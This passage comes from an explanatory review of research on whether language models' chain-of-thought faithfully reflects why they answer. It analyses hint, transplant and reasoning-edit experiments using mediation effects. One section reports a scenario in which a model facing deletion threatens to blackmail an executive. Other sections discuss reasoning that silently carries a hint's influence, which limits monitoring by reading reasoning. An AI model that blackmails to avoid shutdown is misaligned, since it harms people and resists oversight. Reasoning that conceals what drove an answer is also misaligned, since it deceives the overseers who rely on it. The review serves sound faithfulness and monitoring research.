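Keeping only runs that answer B overstates the indirect effect, because reasoning that favours B makes that answer more likely, so the runs kept contain more of it. In the second row, the chance of B after the transplant is 0.826 × 0.80 + 0.174 × 0.05 = 0.670, and subtracting the baseline of 0.125 gives an estimated indirect effect of 0.545. Keeping only runs whose reasoning doesn't mention the professor understates the effect here, because most of the reasoning that favours B mentions the professor. For a model that often mentioned the professor in order to disagree, the same filter would raise the estimate.

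None of these filters affects the NDE for a single question with independent noise, because the NDE uses reasoning from the plain prompt. Zaman and Srivastava used greedy decoding to generate reasoning in their main tests of hints. Greedy decoding produces only one chain of thought per prompt, so a filter removes whole questions, which can change both effects. The estimates may be accurate for the remaining questions but unrepresentative of the full test.

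Classifying whether a chain-of-thought acknowledges the hint introduces further error. For their main count of unmentioned hints, Zaman and Srivastava used the language model gpt-oss-20b as a judge. They compared its labels with their own on 100 cases in which the answer had switched. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time, but only 36% of the texts it flagged as acknowledging the hint did so (precision), and it found only 31% of the texts that did (recall).

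These rates imply that the judge correctly flagged 5 texts, wrongly flagged 9 and missed 11. Of the 86 texts it labelled silent, 11 (about 13%) had acknowledged the hint's influence. This share is lower than the recall might suggest because most of the texts really were silent.

The mediation analysis appears to use a stricter search for words related to the hint. Zaman and Srivastava left Qwen-3-32B out of the analysis of the professor's opinion on OpenbookQA because all of its reasoning contained such words, although the judge had labelled 55 of its 84 switched cases silent. A word search catches most of the mentions that the judge misses, but it also discards reasoning that mentions the professor only to reject the suggestion. Removing those texts would tend to raise the estimated indirect effect.

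Running the analysis on all hinted reasoning, and then separately on silent and non-silent texts, would show how much the filter affects the results. The estimate for silent reasoning would still be useful for understanding what a reader could miss.

### Transplanting the first part of the reasoning

*Thought Branches* traces where in the reasoning a hint takes effect. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, MMLU questions with and without a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They ran each version 100 times and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of runs ending in the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked by hand one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

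They then cut the text after its first sentence, placed that sentence after the plain question and had the model finish the reasoning and answer 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they transplanted more sentences, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase.

A partial transplant has a different mediator from a full one. With r(i) for the first i sentences, the quantity is:

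E[Y when the prompt is x* and the reasoning begins with r(i)] − E[Y(x*, R(x*))]

The model writes the remaining sentences without the hint. If the transplanted sentences lead it to write further sentences in favour of B, that influence counts towards the indirect effect of r(i). In an ordinary hinted run, the hint is in the prompt and can also shape the later sentences directly. The transplant removes the hint's direct influence on those sentences, which therefore belongs to the direct path around r(i), even though it passes through written reasoning.

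Suppose the model answers B in 10% of plain runs and 65% of hinted runs, a total effect of 0.55. Transplanting the first half of the hinted reasoning raises the share to 20%, and transplanting all of it raises the share to 50%. The indirect effect is therefore 0.10 through the first half and 0.40 through the whole text, which leaves remainders of 0.45 and 0.15. The model is the same in both cases, but the second remainder is smaller because more of the reasoning is counted as part of the mediator instead of the direct path.

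A low value early in the curve may therefore mean that the hint mostly affects sentences the experimenter hasn't transplanted yet, so it doesn't show that the hint bypasses the reasoning. The experiment also doesn't place reasoning from the plain prompt after the hinted prompt, so it doesn't measure the natural direct effect.

Selecting texts by their answer makes the rise harder to attribute to the hint, because reasoning that ended in B will often lead to B again, whatever caused it. In the invented numbers, only 12.5% of plain runs answer B, and 64% of the runs that do have reasoning for B. If an experimenter put the reasoning from those B-answering runs back after the same plain prompt, the model would answer B in 0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.05 = 53% of cases, up from 12.5%, without any hint. With reasoning from hinted runs that answer B, the figure is 67%, so the selection accounts for much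 of the rise.

A better control would take reasoning generated from the plain prompt that happened to end in the hinted answer, cut it at the same points, and transplant it in the same way. If the resulting curve had the same shape, the gradual rise would reflect how this model usually builds up to an answer, and the hint would mainly make reasoning that ends in the hinted answer more common.

One result in *Thought Branches* avoids this problem because it uses the full collection of reasoning texts. This model often starts to reconsider with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often when the prompt had a hint. This is direct evidence that hints change the reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much that change affects the answer.

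### Names on a job application

*Thought Branches* also analyzes ordinary runs, without transplants. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate whose CV stayed the same while the name changed to suggest a Black woman, a white man or another combination of race and gender. The model produced 500 responses for each type of name on each of eight prompts. The researchers grouped similar sentences and used regression to estimate how much of the difference in interview rates between Black women and white men disappeared after controlling for which kinds of sentence appeared.

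The average was 77.5%, and the mediated effect was statistically significant for five of the eight CVs. This figure resembles the share of a total effect that passes through the reasoning, but it depends on stronger assumptions than a transplant does. The mediator is a list of sentence types, so anything else in the text that affects both those sentences and the decision can distort the estimate.

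A regression also can't distinguish a sentence that changes the decision from one that only states it. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a refusal 99% of the time, but resampling showed that it had a tiny effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. If such sentences are among the mediators, the mediated share can approach 100% even for a model whose answer was fixed before it began to write.

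### False evidence and bare assertions in medicine

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated the partial transplants with two kinds of misleading cue. An evidence cue makes a false clinical claim, such as "Segment VIII is functionally integrated with the left hepatic ductal drainage system." An answer cue only asserts that a particular option is correct. For each question, both cues support the same wrong option.

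Across 8,627 questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B chose that option 12% of the time without a cue, 63% with the evidence cue and 73% with the answer cue. The total effects are about 51 and 61 percentage points. For the transplants, Linzmayer and Elhadad chose 40 silent chains of thought that ended in the wrong option, 20 for each cue. They cut each chain at every fourth sentence, placed the part before the cut after the question without the cue, and sampled 30 continuations.

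| Measure (median over 20 texts) | Evidence cue | Answer cue |
|---|---|---|
| Point in the text where the wrong option reaches 50% | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Average share of wrong answers across all cuts | 0.56 | 0.24 |

A value of 0.35 means about a third of the way through the text, so reasoning written with the evidence cue led to the wrong option much earlier than reasoning written with the answer cue. This may be because the model can reason from a clinical claim at the start, whereas an asserted letter has no content to build on until the model compares the options.

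Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that they had no matching texts from prompts without a cue, so the late rise with the answer cue could just reflect where this model ordinarily commits to an answer. The difference between the cues is more informative than either curve alone, because both sets of texts were selected in the same way. But the selection may still have affected the two sets differently. Silent reasoning that adopted the wrong answer was rarer with the evidence cue, so the 20 texts for that cue may be less typical of the runs they came from.

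In a subset of 1,153 questions, this model adopted the wrong option under one of the two cues in 1,779 runs, and its reasoning was silent in only 208 of them. The transplant results therefore apply to a small minority of the runs in which the cue succeeded. The judge that labeled the reasoning as silent or not was much more reliable than the one in Zaman and Srivastava's study, agreeing with a human on 97 of 100 cases.

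Linzmayer and Elhadad required that the cue raise the rate of wrong answers by more than 20 percentage points, but they estimated that rate from ten runs per condition, so questions could also pass by chance. A question on which the model chose the wrong option 30% of the time with or without the cue would pass about 11% of the time.

They also studied 40 silent texts in which the model had resisted the cue. They placed the beginning of each text after the prompt that still contained the cue, and the model chose the wrong option less often as they included more of the text. The rate of wrong answers fell to 50% at 0.29 of the way through the text with the evidence cue and at 0.55 with the answer cue. With the whole text in place, the median rate was 3% with the evidence cue and 28% with the answer cue.

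This second experiment measures a different effect from the first. The reasoning and the prompt both come from the cued condition, so the full transplant repeats the end of an ordinary run. The 28% shows that the answer cue often produced the wrong option even after reasoning that had originally led to a different one. Measuring a natural direct effect would require using reasoning generated from the prompt without the cue, and including it whichever option it led to.

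### Exchanging reasoning between models

The experiments described so far change the question. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead swapped reasoning between models, so that one answered using text another had written. They used questions on which people legitimately disagree, and compared the model's probabilities for the answer options with the distribution of human answers.

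The source of the reasoning accounted for 99% of the variance in accuracy (whether the answering model's top option was right). But the answering model, which read the reasoning, accounted for over 80% of the variance in how well its ranking of the options matched the human ranking. The text's influence on accuracy grew steadily as the reasoning progressed, while the ranking depended largely on the answering model throughout.

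A share of variance is not an indirect effect. Suppose two models exchange reasoning, with these accuracies:

| Answering model | Reasoning from model 1 | Reasoning from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Changing the reasoning alters accuracy by 0.20, and changing the answering model alters it by 0.02. Variance uses squared differences, so an effect ten times as large accounts for a hundred times as much variance, and the reasoning's share is 0.20² / (0.20² + 0.02²), or 99%. The share also depends on which models are compared. If both had written equally good reasoning, the reasoning would explain little of the variance even if each model followed it completely.

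The prompt stays the same in this design, so the result can't show how much of a hint's effect would pass through the reasoning. It does show that the conclusion can depend on which outcome is measured. The text could appear to determine almost everything when only the chosen letter is recorded, even if the answering model matters more to how all the options are ranked. Zaman and Srivastava use probabilities, which capture shifts that never change the chosen letter, but the probability of a single hinted option still leaves out most of the ranking.

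### Edits that imply one correct answer

When an experimenter edits ordinary reasoning, it is often unclear how much the answer should change. *Breaking the Chain* avoids this problem by using structures from which a fixed rule computes the answer. In RiceChem, for example, the model marks items on a chemistry rubric as true or false, and their weights add up to a grade, so changing one mark implies a specific new grade. The other tests use answers to sub-questions about a factual claim (AVeriTeC), a query on a table (TabFact) and a step-by-step record of a program's variables (CRUXEval).

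The experiment changes the structure from m to m′ while holding the input fixed, so it measures a controlled effect of the mediator on the answer, not an indirect effect of the input. Its advantage is that the target answer is known, because a model that relied entirely on the structure and calculated correctly would always give the answer implied by m′.

The study covers twelve models. Six of them, from the Qwen 3 family, have a built-in reasoning mode, which the researchers disabled. These are the results for the largest, Qwen3-235B, as the share of cases in which its answer matched the structure:

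| Test | Its own structure | Edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| TabFact | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| CRUXEval | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

On CRUXEval, the model's answer usually matched its own record of the program but seldom matched an edited one, because the model could work out the output directly from the code. Smaller models sometimes followed edits more often, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47% of cases. On RiceChem, where the grade depends on adding up the rubric, larger models generally did better. Edits may understate how much a model uses its own text, since *Thought Branches* found that edited sentences changed decisions less than resampled ones.

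A model can also fail to match an edited structure because it misapplies the rule. To test this, the researchers gave models a tool that computed the answer from the structure the model passed to it. In most cases, the gap between how often answers matched the model's own structure and how often they matched both that structure and the edited one then fell below 0.03. This suggests that difficulty with the calculation explained many failures. But the tool also changes the causal graph, because the input can now affect the answer only through what the model passes to the tool. So a small gap with the tool doesn't show that the model would rely on the structure without it.

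Selection affects one of the study's main findings. The researchers introduced errors when the model's structure was correct and corrected errors when it was wrong. Models followed the introduced errors more often than the corrections, which the study describes as an asymmetry in how they respond to edits. But the model had already made a mistake in the corrected cases, so those cases are probably harder on average. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of edit to the same question, for instance by giving the model a correct structure and then a faulty one, regardless of what it had written.

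Training Qwen-3-8B to prefer answers that followed edited structures raised the share of RiceChem cases in which the model matched both structures from 0.52 to 0.73. On AVeriTeC, the same method raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92, but the share of cases that matched both structures barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.29. A model can therefore become much better at a task without its answers depending more on the structure it writes.

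### Classifying the causal graph

*Correlation or Causation* classifies models by which arrows lead to the answer, based on its two experiments. One substitutes random reasoning, and the other adds a wrong suggestion but keeps the reasoning. The paper draws an arrow if accuracy changes significantly (p < 0.01).

| Type | Instruction affects answer | Reasoning affects answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | no | yes |
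| Common cause | yes | no |
| Full connection | yes | yes |
| Isolation | no | no |

Models of the same type can differ greatly in how much random reasoning lowers their accuracy. GPT-4 on multiplication and DeepSeek-R1 on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, both count as causal chains, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 0.816 to 0.040 and DeepSeek-R1's fell only from 0.807 to 0.740. A drop of 1.8 percentage points after a wrong suggestion was enough to classify DeepSeek-R1 as fully connected on addition. Testing on more questions could detect even smaller effects, which could change a model's type.

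The study reports effect sizes as a percentage of the largest possible drop, but it assigns types by statistical significance alone. A non-significant result doesn't establish that an arrow is absent. For example, GPT-4's accuracy on FOLIO, another logic test, fell by about 5 points with random reasoning, and the study treats this as no effect.

The experiment with wrong suggestions may be more useful than the classification. The description of the results suggests that the fixed reasoning is the model's own default text. If so, adding the suggestion while keeping that text gives a natural direct effect (NDE) on accuracy. For GPT-4 on addition, accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.826, an NDE of −0.172. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 0.996 to 0.978, an NDE of −0.018. Measuring the natural indirect effect would require reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the suggestion. Random reasoning can't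 replace it, because no suggestion would lead the model to write such text.

### The studies and what they estimate

| Study | What changes | Reasoning used | Outcome | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues, natural effects | content of the question | probably the model's own | accuracy, probably by the original answer | pure direct and pure indirect effects, with signs reversed |
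| Paul and colleagues, "controlled" effects | content of the question | GPT-4's | accuracy, probably by the original answer | the same contrasts with another model's reasoning |
| Zaman and Srivastava | a hint | the model's own, if the hinted text is silent | probability of the hinted option | pure direct and pure indirect effects for selected cases |
| *Thought Branches*, exam questions | length of the transplanted text | start of a silent text that ended in the hinted answer | share of hinted answers | effect of selected partial reasoning after the plain prompt |
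| *Thought Branches*, job applications | candidate's name | the model's own, in ordinary runs | decision to interview | mediated share from a regression |
| Linzmayer and Elhadad | length of the transplanted text, for two kinds of cue | start of a silent text that adopted the wrong option | share of wrong answers the cue supports | effect of selected partial reasoning after the prompt without the cue |
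| Chen and colleagues | author of the reasoning and answering model | exchanged between models | accuracy and ranking of options | shares of variance |
| *Breaking the Chain* | the intermediate structure | edited | agreement with a fixed rule | controlled effect of the mediator |
| *Correlation or Causation* | a wrong suggestion, or the reasoning | fixed, or random | accuracy | probable natural direct effect, effect of an edit, and type of graph |

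## Whether a model uses transplanted reasoning as it uses its own

Almost all experiments that measure direct and indirect effects replace or edit a model's reasoning and then record its answer. They rely on the assumption that changing the text does not change how the model uses it.

Formally, the premise can't fail, because the function g in Y = g(x, r, V) is the trained network, and its weights stay the same whoever wrote r. Y(x, r) is therefore well defined for any text, even nonsense. But researchers usually want to explain what the reasoning does in an ordinary run, and g may handle the texts produced in ordinary runs differently from those supplied by experimenters. For example, a network could have learned to rely on reasoning that looks sound and to go back to the question when something looks wrong. An experimenter who pasted in a faulty text would then find that the answer hardly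 depended on it, even though the answer did depend on the model's reasoning in ordinary runs.

### Altered sums in three-digit additions

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found signs of such a switch in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They chose adding two three-digit numbers as the task because the model may be able to do it without written steps. For 111 + 435, the reasoning adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546, and states the total twice before the answer. They generated 256 texts in this format, altered one number at a time, and checked what the model wrote next. If "511 + 30" becomes "611 + 30", a model that relies on that line should continue with 641.

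On average, the model's next number followed the alteration 39.3% of the time. At one step, the model only had to copy the finished total into the sentence "So the sum is 546". When that total was altered, the model copied the altered version about half the time and otherwise wrote the original. But the edit left "541 + 5" in place, so the model could have worked out 546 again from those numbers. The result therefore doesn't establish Kang and colleagues' conclusion that the model had determined its answer independently of the reasoning in at least half of the cases.

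A single edit can make a step look unimportant simply because the rest of the text contradicts the edit. In a further test, the number 511 appeared twice, as the result of one sum and the start of the next. Altering only the first copy changed the next total in 9.4% of cases, and altering only the second changed it in 21.1%. Altering both changed it in 100% of cases, even though the text then contained the false sum 111 + 400 = 611. Similarly, when Kang and colleagues altered only the last copy of the total, the model always gave the user the original answer, but when they altered the last two copies, it gave the altered answer 99.2% of the time.

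Kang and colleagues also let the model continue its reasoning after the error. They labelled 60 continuations by hand and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label all 3,072.

| Category | What the model does | Hand labels | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | points out the error and redoes the sum | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | carries the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
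| Recovery | adds a needless step that brings the total back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | reasons with the error, then states the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The 60 hand-labeled continuations came from only five addition problems. Claude gave the same label on 57 of the 60, so its figures for the full set are probably better estimates of how common each category is. In both sets of labels, the model usually detected the error.

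### Freezing the attention pattern

To find out what changes inside the network, Kang and colleagues left the text unchanged and inserted the hidden state of an altered number at one layer at a time, during the step that adds the tens digit. The model used the altered number when they inserted it in the middle layers, from 5 to 19, but mostly gave the original result when they inserted it earlier or later. They propose that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the network then takes its information from elsewhere. On this account, insertions in the middle layers work because they come after this check but before the network has settled on a result.

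To test this explanation, they recorded the attention weights from 20 unaltered additions and imposed them on the 256 altered ones, so that the network had to read from its usual positions. As a control, they did the same with weights from 20 altered additions.

| Attention weights | Next number follows the alteration |
|---|---|
| free to adjust | 21.1% |
| from unaltered additions | 73.3% |
| from altered additions | 14.7% |

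The control makes it unlikely that freezing the weights alone explains the rise. This is good evidence that the network normally reads the running total from this step and shifts its attention when the total looks wrong. If so, the ordinary editing result of 21.1% greatly understates how much the model relies on the unedited step.

The result is clearest for the tens digit. Kang and colleagues report that weights from unaltered additions generally raised the rate at other steps too, but that both kinds of frozen weights lowered it when the model copied the finished total. They suspect that imposing weights from another problem does some general damage. Their unaltered texts were standardised versions of what the model writes, so the baseline was not exactly the model's own reasoning.

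How a model responds to altered reasoning varies by model and task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose training relied heavily on mathematics, followed altered numbers much more often than GPT-OSS-20B. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), changing an intermediate value in a long multiplication could change the later steps as the arithmetic required. Some interventions failed, for instance because the model had learned shortcuts for multiplying by 0 or 1.

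### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

Arithmetic edits introduce errors, which a competent model ought to resist. *Thought Branches* tested sentences that contain no error. In its main scenario, a model acts as an email assistant that a company is about to wipe, and it can threaten to expose an executive's affair. The researchers inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's reasoning or from a different run of the same model. They also had the model regenerate its reasoning many times from the chosen point, and selected a sentence with the intended meaning from the results.

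Handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated the behaviour entirely. The researchers also compared the text just before and after each insertion. This table gives the share of insertions that had no visible effect on the text that followed:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
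|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than sentences from another model, which suggests that a sentence's fit with its context matters more than which model wrote it. However, the immediate differences were modest, with resampled sentences shifting the model's plan in 67.4% of cases, compared with 62.0% to 64.7% for the others.

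Part of the advantage may come from the content of the resampled sentences. One of them, "However, that's speculative", responds to the plan the model has just proposed, whereas "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. The model may also already be close to changing course at points where it would express doubt unprompted. In mathematics, resampled sentences were the kind that most often had no visible effect, so edits don't always understate the influence of reasoning.

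### Detecting inserted text and reacting to it

A model might react to a transplant because it recognises that somebody else supplied the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as a choice between indie games and blockbusters. They inserted the beginning of a line of reasoning for the option the model normally rejects, let the model continue, and then asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from somebody else. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged unaltered text and identified about 35% of the insertions, giving a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text) of 67.6%. It moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases.

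Detection and resistance were almost unrelated across models, with a correlation of 0.08. In a quarter of the cases with inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but said the text was its own. Asking a model whether it noticed a transplant is therefore a poor test of whether the transplant changed its behaviour. A foreign style mainly increased detection, while a conflict with the model's usual preference mainly increased resistance.

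Open models seem worse at detection. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four of them and found accuracy only modestly above chance when the instructions warned that someone might have changed the reasoning, and at chance without the warning. Replacing the entire text with another model's reasoning on the same problem was often no easier to detect. These results are reassuring about suspicion that a model can report, but the attention shifts Kang and colleagues describe can occur without any report.

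A model's next-token predictions also depend on who wrote the text it is reading. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read one another's responses to the same 20 prompts. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions, which is low when the model is confident. Every model was most confident when reading its own text. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and in a base model without further training, and it was largest in models with about 70 billion parameters. They traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token was, which influenced the model's confidence in what came next. The result means that answer probabilities could change when the wording is unfamiliar, though it doesn't prove that a model relies more on the content of its own reasoning.

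Style can also affect how a model continues. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine models' correct reasoning with seven kinds of edit. The models usually recovered. Expressions of doubt rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences, and in one example a model wrote "Wait" even after a correct step from another model. Paraphrasing the reasoning instead lowered the share of sentences expressing doubt in the continuation from the usual 15.3% to 7.6%. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although the paraphrases kept the meaning.

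*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found no such sensitivity in an experiment with smaller differences between texts. The experiment exchanged reasoning on 100 addition problems between an earlier and a later training stage of one model. It found no reliable evidence that the later training changed how much it mattered which stage had written the text. Two stages of one model probably write alike, so the result is only weak evidence about reasoning from an unrelated model, as in Paul and colleagues' tests with text by GPT-4.

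### Why natural effects are less exposed

A natural effect uses an entire chain of thought that the model wrote itself, so the style is familiar and no experimenter has made one line contradict the next. Most of the problems in the addition experiment therefore don't apply. The model also readily followed an alteration made consistently in both places, which suggests that a coherent text keeps much of its influence.

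The remaining problem is that the model wrote the reasoning for a different prompt, which affects the NDE and NIE unequally. For the NDE, the transplanted reasoning never mentions the professor in the question. This needn't look strange, because models often leave hints unmentioned in ordinary hinted runs. For the NIE, the model may read reasoning that defers to a professor the question never mentions.

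In the invented example, 48 of the 60 texts for B in every 100 hinted runs mention the professor. Suppose the professor's absence from the plain prompt reduces the chance of B from 80% to 40% for those 48 texts. The chance of B after the transplant is then 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.308, and the NIE is 0.308 − 0.125 = 0.183 instead of 0.375. The total direct effect rises from 0.19 to 0.382, because it includes whatever effect the transplant fails to carry over. Both figures are correct by definition, but a reader could easily conclude from them that most of the hint's influence bypassed the reasoning in ordinary runs.

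The model also recomputes its hidden states when it reads old reasoning after a new prompt. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) finds that how much this recomputation alters the direct effect depends on which patient attribute changes in the prompt. With only the reasoning tokens fixed, the direct effect of a query about the drug thyroxine was about 22% of the total effect, higher than when the hidden states were fixed too. For the patient's sex, the direct effect was about 8%, and fixing the hidden states changed it little.

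### Checks on a transplant

One check that takes little compute is to calculate how probable the transplanted text is after its new prompt. Positivity requires only that this probability be above zero, but here it is more useful to compare it with the probabilities of texts the model writes for that prompt itself. For example, if a 300-token text has an average log-probability of −0.30 per token after the hinted prompt and −0.33 after the plain one, the whole text is about 8,000 times less likely after the plain prompt, since e⁹ ≈ 8,100. That drop could be spread over all 300 tokens, so that no single word looks out of place, or it could come entirely from the word "professor", which would then be very surprising to the model. The experimenter should therefore look at individual tokens as well as the average.

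A text can pass this check and still have an unusual effect. In *Thought Branches*, an automated agent used token probabilities to construct the sentences it inserted, but these were still less effective than resampled ones.

A sham transplant repeats the procedure without the change under study. The simplest version is the earlier check for software faults, which takes reasoning generated from the plain prompt and puts it back after that prompt. This can't detect a reaction to foreign text, but it provides a benchmark for comparing other transplants. In the example, the model answers B after 80% of its own texts for B, but after only (0.12 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.40) / 0.60 = 48% of the transplanted texts for B.

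That gap of 32 points could arise because the plain prompt doesn't mention the professor, or because the hinted reasoning contains weaker arguments. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could use a prompt that mentions a professor but suggests no answer, such as "A Stanford Professor wrote this question." Reasoning written for that prompt would sometimes mention the professor too. If the model followed this reasoning less often after the plain prompt than after the prompt it was written for, the mismatch would explain at least part of the gap.

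Edits to single sentences need a different sham, one that replaces the original sentence with a resampled sentence of the same meaning. A change in the answer would then measure the effect of rewording. For partial transplants, the experimenter can also compare the frequency of expressions of doubt in the continuation with the model's usual rate, as von Recum and colleagues did.

### Repair as a form of reasoning

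Defenders of written reasoning can reply that a model that corrects an error is reasoning well. A person who finds a mistake in their notes and redoes the sum is still using the notes. Kang and colleagues partly agree. They criticise a test by Lanham and colleagues that treats reasoning as unfaithful when inserting an error leaves the final answer unchanged, because a model can reach the original answer by openly correcting the error. Following the error and correcting it both suggest that the model uses its reasoning, but they lead to different answers.

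The reply works best for corrections that appear in the text, which were about two thirds of the continuations. It doesn't cover recovery and override, which together made up over a fifth, and in which the model reached the right answer without written steps that justify it. Even a written correction is ambiguous, as Kang and colleagues point out, because the model may already have computed the final answer and write "Wait" only because the altered line conflicts with it. The reply also doesn't help when the experimenter requires an answer immediately after the transplant. The model then can't write a correction, so any repair happens in its hidden states and counts towards the direct effect.

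Faithful repair also doesn't show how the model used its reasoning before the edit. Once the model corrects a sum, its answer depends on new steps that the original run didn't contain.

With hints, it is hard to decide what counts as repair. Suppose hinted reasoning falsely links the Hohokam with temple mounds, and the model accepts this when the prompt includes the professor's opinion but rejects it when the prompt doesn't. If the opinion makes the model less critical of its own reasoning, that is a real interaction between the hint and the text, and it belongs in the estimate. If the model rejects the claim only because the transplanted text refers to a professor the prompt doesn't mention, the experiment has created the scepticism. Both cases lower the NIE in the same way, so telling them apart requires a sham transplant as well as the four average answers.

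## What the effects say about faithfulness

Several researchers have proposed that reasoning is faithful when the question has no direct effect on the answer and a large indirect effect through the text. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) calls this the ideal arrangement, with the written reasoning as the only cause of the answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, turn it into a definition. Reasoning is faithful if, for every question x and text r:

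P(Y | x, r) = P(Y | r)

Once the text is fixed, the question makes no further difference. Most readers want something else from faithful reasoning, which is to learn why the model gave its answer. An argument with four premises connects the two ideas:

1. Reasoning is faithful if a reader can learn from it what determined the answer.
2. If a reader can learn this, the question affects the answer only through the text.
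3. If the question affects the answer only through the text, a reader can learn from the text what determined the answer.
4. A direct effect of zero and a large indirect effect show that the question affects the answer only through the text.

The first premise is a definition. The fourth is nearly right, but a natural direct effect can be zero when a controlled direct effect is not, as in the aspirin example, and effects can cancel across questions. The second and third premises have more serious problems.

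### Answers that have to consult the question

Suppose the model writes that the temple-mound builders were the Mississippians and never mentions an answer letter. The reference question lists Mississippian as option A, and the changed question swaps the options to make it B. The model writes the same reasoning for both questions and picks the right letter each time. The natural direct effect on the probability of B is then 1 and the natural indirect effect is 0, the worst possible score for faithfulness. Yet the written reasoning gives the reason for the answer, and the model used the question only to find the matching letter.

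Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a system to satisfy their definition. They trained models on examples in which the answer follows the supplied reasoning even if the question contains a misleading cue or is missing. They also blocked attention from the answer's tokens to the question's tokens. But they left the options visible in multiple-choice tests, so that the model could match its conclusion to one of them, and the proposition visible in true-or-false questions. They warn that if the answer had to depend on the reasoning text alone from the start of training, the model might produce reasoning that just reveals the answer.

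One of their scores is the share of answers that change when a different question replaces the original but the reasoning stays fixed. The method cut this share from 0.358 to 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy. On StrategyQA, where the proposition stayed visible, the share rose from 0.382 to 0.480, possibly because the replacement question contained a new proposition, which a competent model should judge afresh.

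The objection is weaker for the professor's hint. The options are the same with and without the hint, so the need to look them up can't explain a direct effect of the hint. A direct effect is therefore more informative when the model could ignore the change to the question and still apply the reasoning soundly.

Faithful reasoning can also have no indirect effect. The earlier line in which the model deferred to the expert had none, but a reader would know from it why the model answered B.

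### Accurate reasoning that the answer doesn't need

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that a pure causal chain from question to reasoning to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. It isn't necessary because the text might accurately report earlier internal reasoning that also determines the answer directly. This is likely when the question is easy. The model could work out the answer before writing anything, then write down its actual grounds for that answer, and neither the text nor the final answer would depend on the other.

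*Correlation or Causation* interprets the same causal graph much less favorably, treating the chain-of-thought as a post-hoc explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Both interpretations predict a large direct effect and an indirect effect near zero, so mediation analysis can't distinguish them. Evidence that the model settled on an answer early can't distinguish them either, because the model may have decided early for the reasons the chain-of-thought gives. Distinguishing them would require comparing those reasons with the computation inside the network.

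nostalgebraist also doubts that the pure chain is desirable. The essay imagines a machine that takes control of a person's voice and makes them announce that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine then switches off just before they name the main language of Paris. Saying "French" contradicts the speech, and an experimenter who requires answers to follow the supplied reasoning would count it as unfaithful. But it is the honest answer.

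This is a good defence of models that reject planted errors, but it is less reassuring for someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. If the answer doesn't depend on the text, an inaccurate text doesn't hurt the model's performance, so training for correct answers does little to keep the text accurate.

### Influence that the text carries without revealing

The third premise is mistaken because a chain-of-thought can carry an influence without disclosing it. In the invented numbers for the mound-builder question, 60 of every 100 hinted runs produce a text for B, and 48 of those texts mention the professor. About 66% of the B answers come with reasoning that mentions the professor. If the model stopped mentioning the professor but argued for B just as often and just as effectively, that share would fall to zero, while the natural indirect effect would stay at 0.375 and the natural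 direct effect at 0.24.

*Thought Branches* calls such silent influence "nudged reasoning". A hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the changes add up. An earlier post on the same experiments, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests that a sentence favouring an answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without a hint and a 10% chance with one.

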